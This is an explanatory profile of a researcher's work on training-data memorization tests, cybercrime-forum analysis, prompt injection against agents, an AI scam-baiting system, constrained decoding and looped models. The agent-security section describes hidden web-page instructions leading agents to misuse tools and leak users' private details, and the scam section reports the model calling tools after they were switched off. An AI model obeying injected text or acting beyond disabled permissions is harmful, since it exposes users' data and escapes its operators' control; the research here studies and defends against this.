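*Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, including Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) studied memorization by testing whether music and video generators reproduce their training data. When the team gave music generators lyrics that sounded like those of a well-known song but used different words, the output was on average 91% similar to the original. Random lyrics gave 13.7%, and paraphrases that kept the meaning but not the sound gave 42.2%. A video generator given only the altered lyrics produced scenes like those in the original music videos.

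Resemblance to a famous song is more direct evidence of memorization than a membership score, because anyone can hear it. But famous songs probably appear many times in the training data, as copies and covers, so the result may not apply to obscure songs.

### Does the test notice names?

The choice of reference model mattered less in the medical study than in the 2023 one. Replacing PubMed-BERT with an ordinary BERT model lowered recall from 79.2% to 71.5%, still far above the 15.6% from using loss alone.

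Another objection is that the test may not measure what patients care about. Hospitals often pseudonymize their notes before using them, replacing names and other identifying details. Vakili and Dalianis (2023), in *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails*, examined whether the medical test reflects the benefit of doing this. They took sentences with names from ClinicalBERT's training data and made a second version with names the model had not seen in those sentences. If the test were sensitive to names, it should have done much worse on the second version, but the AUC fell only from 0.882 to 0.865.

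So the test result depends on the record as a whole and hardly at all on the name in it. If a hospital replaced every name before training, the model couldn't leak any real ones, but it would look almost as risky on the test as before. A hospital therefore shouldn't use the test to judge whether pseudonymization has worked. This doesn't undermine the finding that the models memorize their training data. Vakili and Dalianis got an AUC of 0.916 when they repeated the test on a random sample of the training notes.

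### Large models that read their data once

Mireshghallah later co-wrote studies without Berg-Kirkpatrick that provide some of the best evidence on the limits of membership inference. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests, including the near-copies method, on data from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The models had up to 12 billion parameters. No test had an AUC above 0.6, except on computer code.

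They suggest several reasons. Developers usually train a large model on each text only about once, while the models in the 2022 studies went through their data more than ten times. Unseen texts also overlap with the training data. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles appeared somewhere in it. And good reference models are hard to find, because most large models are trained on much the same web pages.

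Some earlier successes were also illusory. One popular benchmark used old Wikipedia articles as members and new ones as non-members, so a test could succeed just by telling old from new. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple word-counting program that identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate without using the language model. The main medical result is less open to this objection because its members and non-members came from the same collection. But the 2022 paper also compared the members with non-members from a different set of medical notes, and the AUC of the loss test rose from 0.66 to 0.81 for the same model.

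Wang and his co-authors avoided the problem by testing models partway through training. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the texts a model has already been trained on should be the same kind as those it hasn't. None of the six tests they tried did significantly better than chance on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They left out tests that use many reference models because those required too much computation.

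Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, had already tried that. They trained more than 4,000 models, the largest with about a billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for most tests. Their attacks clearly beat guessing, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained the target model the usual way, with one pass through the data. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. This effect of repetition helps explain why the tests did so well on the medical and fine-tuned models.

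Hayes and his co-authors also found that a text can be identifiable as training data but still very hard to extract from the model. Of the 1,000 texts that their test flagged most strongly for one model, 713 were in its training data. But even the easiest of those to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

The tests did slightly better in the most recent study. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 of them on the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and public training data. The best average AUC was 0.68, and collections of maths problems were much easier to detect than other data. The scores may be higher partly because the team excluded non-members that shared much of their wording with the training data. Duan and his co-authors had found that such a filter makes members easier to pick out.

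When Shi and his co-authors deliberately used members and non-members of different kinds, the AUCs of some tests changed by as much as 0.42. This is a serious problem for anyone checking a commercial model whose training data is secret. Unless they have non-members that closely match the suspected members, they can't tell whether a high score reflects memorization or just a difference in topic, style or date.

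## How did he come to work on security, and what does he study now?

In 2017, Berg-Kirkpatrick and seven colleagues wrote his first two security papers, about online forums where criminals trade stolen accounts, spam services and malicious software. He already knew at least two of the seven through language research. Greg Durrett had worked on Ocular, and Jonathan Kummerfeld had written a 2015 paper on training methods with Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein. One of the forum papers cites that paper for its own training. So he probably came to security through people who needed help reading a lot of text.

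### Reading criminal forums

The larger forums had tens of thousands of posts, too many for anyone to read. *Tools for Automated Analysis of Cybercriminal Markets* (Portnoff, Afroz and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that summarizes them by finding the posts about transactions, then extracting the products and prices.

*Identifying Products in Online Cybercrime Marketplaces* (Durrett, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2017) focuses on identifying the products in forum posts. A list of product names isn't enough, because a post can mention things that aren't for sale. The writer of one post, titled "Exploit cleaning?", already has some exploits, which are tools for taking advantage of security flaws, and wants someone to make them undetectable, so the product is the cleaning. The researchers labelled 1,938 posts from four forums by hand and trained classifiers on them.

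Their best system for naming a post's main product was right 87.6% of the time on Darkode, a forum for malware and similar goods, while human annotators averaged 93.0%. But a system trained on Darkode did much worse on other forums. It scored 66.9% on test posts from Hack Forums, compared with 78.6% for the same kind of system trained on Hack Forums.

Vocabulary was a large part of the problem. About half of the product words on Darkode never appeared in the Hack Forums training posts. A system trained on those posts found 76% of the familiar product words on Darkode and only 40% of the unfamiliar ones. The researchers tried grouping words by how people used them in unlabelled posts, the sort of technique Berg-Kirkpatrick had built his early career on, but got no statistically significant improvement. Labelling just 20 Darkode posts raised the system's F1 score, which combines how many products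 it finds with how often it is right, by about 7 points. Extra labels helped much less when a system trained on Darkode was applied to Hack Forums.

Researchers are still working on this kind of extraction. In *Scraping the Shadows*, Bakermans, De Pascale and colleagues (2025) tested three newer models on product listings from darknet markets.

### When a misled model has tools

The membership inference research was about data used to train a model. An AI agent can also leak what its user recently told it.

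Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize a web page, and the page contains text meant for the assistant rather than human readers. If the assistant has no tools, the worst result is probably a bad summary. If it can also read the user's email and contact other websites, it could send private details to a stranger, using permissions the user gave it. This can happen without any bad intentions in the model, because it receives the user's request and the page's text as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably separate the user's instructions from the page's.

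Berg-Kirkpatrick, Fernandes and their colleagues studied this in papers from 2023 and 2024. They found that hidden instructions could make agents misuse their tools, and in the later paper, commercial agents leaked users' private details. Mistral, the French company that makes one of these agents, responded by disabling the feature that allowed the leak.

That change closed one route out, but it couldn't fix the confusion about whose instructions count, which lies in the models themselves and not in any one product. Berg-Kirkpatrick still seems to regard the problem as open in 2026. His current home page lists the security of agents among the "places standard tools can't reach".

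### Keeping scammers talking

In 2025 his group built Chatterbox, a system that uses a language model to pose as a potential victim of online scams (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025). *Victim as a Service*, the paper describing the system, focuses on scams like "pig butchering", in which the scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance before money comes up. It cites an estimate that these scams took $75 billion between 2020 and 2024. Researchers have few complete transcripts, since an undercover investigator would have to keep up each conversation for weeks.

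Chatterbox ran accounts for 37 invented people, each with a fixed biography, on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. The accounts never contacted anyone first. When a scammer wrote to one, a language model replied in character and, if asked, moved the conversation to WhatsApp. It also tried to find out how the scammer collected money. If the scammer suggested one way to pay, the model claimed to have forgotten a password or deleted the app, to get the scammer to reveal another.

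In one pilot conversation, the "victim" was a 53-year-old software engineer called Jason, and the scammer claimed to be a Ukrainian beautician. After five days, the scammer asked to switch apps. The scammer then sent a link to a magazine article about bitcoin and later offered to teach Jason to invest. On day 12, the scammer urged him to install a trading app from outside the official app store.

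Small mistakes could have exposed the system. For example, the model wrote "good morning" in the evening until the researchers supplied the local time with each message.

Over seven weeks, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and the system engaged with 568 of them. Excluding the shortest conversations, the average lasted 7.8 days and 44 messages, and the longest lasted 46 days. The language model cost about $2 a day at peak use. An automated classifier found that scammers tried to make themselves likable in 96% of conversations and appealed to urgency or scarcity in only 7%.

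Only 17% of conversations produced a concrete lead, such as a web link, a payment account or a cryptocurrency address. The figure was 37% for conversations that moved to WhatsApp, but moving may not have made scammers more open, since longer conversations have more time both to move and to produce a lead. The team didn't test whether the information could stop any scams.

The researchers found that letting the model call tools was unreliable, and that it sometimes made calls even when they had switched the ability off. So they wrote simple rules to spot a request for a selfie or a change of app, and a person had to approve each one. They did this for reliability, but the same check would also limit what a manipulated agent could do.

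A person also had to approve the first ten exchanges with each new contact, to avoid deceiving someone innocent. Spokoyny and colleagues removed identifying details from the transcripts, and the university's review board approved the study. In their ethics statement, they argue that the public interest in understanding these scams outweighs the deception. They also acknowledge that many pig-butchering scammers are themselves victims of human trafficking, which complicates that argument.

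### Valid output without distortion

Chatterbox's models sometimes wrote both sides of a conversation, or added a comment about whether a message was appropriate. To reduce this, the researchers made the model write each reply in a fixed data format, using constrained decoding to block any next token that would violate the format. Programmers often use this technique when software has to read a model's output. In a paper from the year before, Berg-Kirkpatrick and his co-authors had found that constrained decoding has a hidden drawback.

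In an invented example, a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of the answers starting with A are valid, while all of those starting with B are. If the model wrote freely, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of all its answers would be valid and start with A, and 10% would be valid and start with B. If the invalid answers were then thrown away, A's share of the rest would be 0.9/10.9, or about 8%.

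Constrained decoding still picks A 90% of the time, because both letters can lead to something valid and so neither is blocked. Once it has picked A, it has to finish with one of the few valid continuations, however low the probability the model assigns them.

Park, Wang and colleagues observed this in a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). They asked Mixtral for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. Then they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. Half of the strings starting with 1 also end in 1, so the model could easily have satisfied both the grammar and the request. Under constrained decoding it did so only 30% of the time, because it often began with 0, which left 00000 as the only string the grammar allowed.

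The correct probability for each next token is

Q(token | text so far) ∝ P(token | text so far) × c(text so far + token)

P is the model's own probability, and c is the chance that the answer would be valid if the model continued without constraints. In the example, c is 0.01 after A and 1 after B. Constrained decoding in effect sets c to 1 whenever any valid continuation exists. Calculating c exactly is impractical because it would require considering every possible continuation.

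The paper's algorithm, ASAp, learns c from experience:

1. It starts with c = 1 for every allowed token and generates an answer by constrained decoding.
2. At each step it records how much probability the grammar blocked.
3. It works backwards from the end of the answer, lowering c for each stage along the way, and then generates another answer with the new values.

If the grammar blocked 99% of the probability immediately after A, a single answer starting with A would lower c there to 0.01. The next answer would then start with A about 8% of the time, as it should.

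Park and colleagues proved that the estimates of c never fall below the true values and eventually converge to them. On code generation and sentence parsing, ASAp often produced answers to which the model assigned higher probability than those from constrained decoding.

### The cost of the correction

The trouble is that "eventually" can take a long time. Suppose the model starts with A 45% of the time and with C 45% of the time, answers starting with either are valid only 1% of the time, and B is as before. After one answer starting with A, the algorithm marks A down but still assumes that answers starting with C are valid. C's share jumps from 45% to 81%, when it should be about 4%. A real grammar can have a huge number of branches like C.

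In a 2025 follow-up, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. When they used it to write test files for SQLite, a database program, its first 100 samples matched the model's true distribution even less well than those from ordinary constrained decoding. Simply discarding invalid files wasn't practical either, since only 2 of 500 were valid.

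Their alternative starts with a valid answer, keeps the beginning, and rewrites the rest by constrained decoding. It then accepts the new version with probability

min{1, [P(new) × q(old | new)] / [P(old) × q(new | old)]}

where q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new version from the old one. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule that Berg-Kirkpatrick and Goyal had used with masked language models in 2021, and here too the total over all possible answers cancels out.

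In the original example with A and B, suppose the program rewrites the whole answer each time. It always accepts a change from A to B, but accepts a change from B to A only 1% of the time, because constrained decoding proposes A 100 times too often relative to B. After 10 rounds, A's share would fall from 90% to 34%, and after 50 it would be very close to the correct 8%.

The researchers tested three versions, which differ in how they choose where to start rewriting, and found that rewriting everything worked best. After ten rounds, the samples were between 2.1 and 5.1 times closer to the model's distribution than those from constrained decoding, as measured by KL divergence.

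They also tried the method on fuzzing, which finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. They gave a fuzzing tool 100 starting files from each method and measured how much of the program's code the tool reached in an hour.

| Source of the starting files | SQLite | libxml2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained decoding | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| ASAp | 29.9% | 11.1% |
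| Best version of the new method | 33.7% | 12.8% |

libxml2 is a library for reading XML files. Oddly, the version that did best here was the furthest of the three from the model's distribution on the SQLite task, although the differences were small. So matching the model more closely doesn't necessarily produce more useful tests. The experiments covered only one model and two programs.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes another solution to the problem. Like ASAp, the method records dead ends, but it discards an answer that goes wrong and starts again instead of forcing it to a valid ending. This makes the samples exact, and the program wastes fewer attempts as the record grows.

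The 2024 paper's account of the problem has held up better than its solution, ASAp. In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a newer method called SHIM came closer than ASAp to the model's distribution on all 14 grammars tested and ran about 4.6 times faster. The comparison capped ASAp at 100 samples per grammar, far fewer than it may need, but even then it was by far the slowest method tested.

### Running the same layers again

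Berg-Kirkpatrick's newest work is on the design of language models. An ordinary model passes text through a stack of layers once. Adding layers can make it better, but the extra parameters take up memory. A looped model runs its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times, so it can do more computation without adding parameters.

Small effects build up over repeated passes. If each pass made the numbers inside the model 10% larger, 50 passes would make them about 117 times larger, and training could break down. *Parcae* (2026) presents a looped model that prevents this by limiting the spectral norm of its injection parameters, the weights that feed the input back into the loop. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any vector, so repeatedly multiplying by a matrix with a norm below 1 makes a signal shrink rather than grow.

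The resulting models beat earlier looped models and ordinary ones with the same number of parameters and the same training data. On practical tasks, they matched models up to twice their size. They mainly save memory, since each extra pass still takes computation.

The researchers also found that, during training, the number of passes through the loop and the amount of data should grow together as the computing budget grows. Once the model is trained, each further pass helps less, and the gains approach a ceiling, so looping for longer won't by itself make a small model much cleverer.

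### What he says about AI himself

Berg-Kirkpatrick writes on his home page that his group tries to treat large generative models "as objects of science rather than black boxes". Their questions include how the models learn, how to control what they produce and how they fail. He says he is "most absorbed" lately by new ways of scaling language models, by generation with guarantees, and by using generative models to read archives that nobody can yet read. The archive work continues his research on early printing.

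He presents security as one of several areas where his group's methods are useful, alongside music and old books, rather than as one of those three interests. UC San Diego's short description of his research doesn't mention it.

He says nothing on his home page about catastrophic risk, privacy or the regulation of AI. Ten authors wrote the ethics statement in the scam paper to defend one experiment, so it isn't good evidence of his own views on those subjects.
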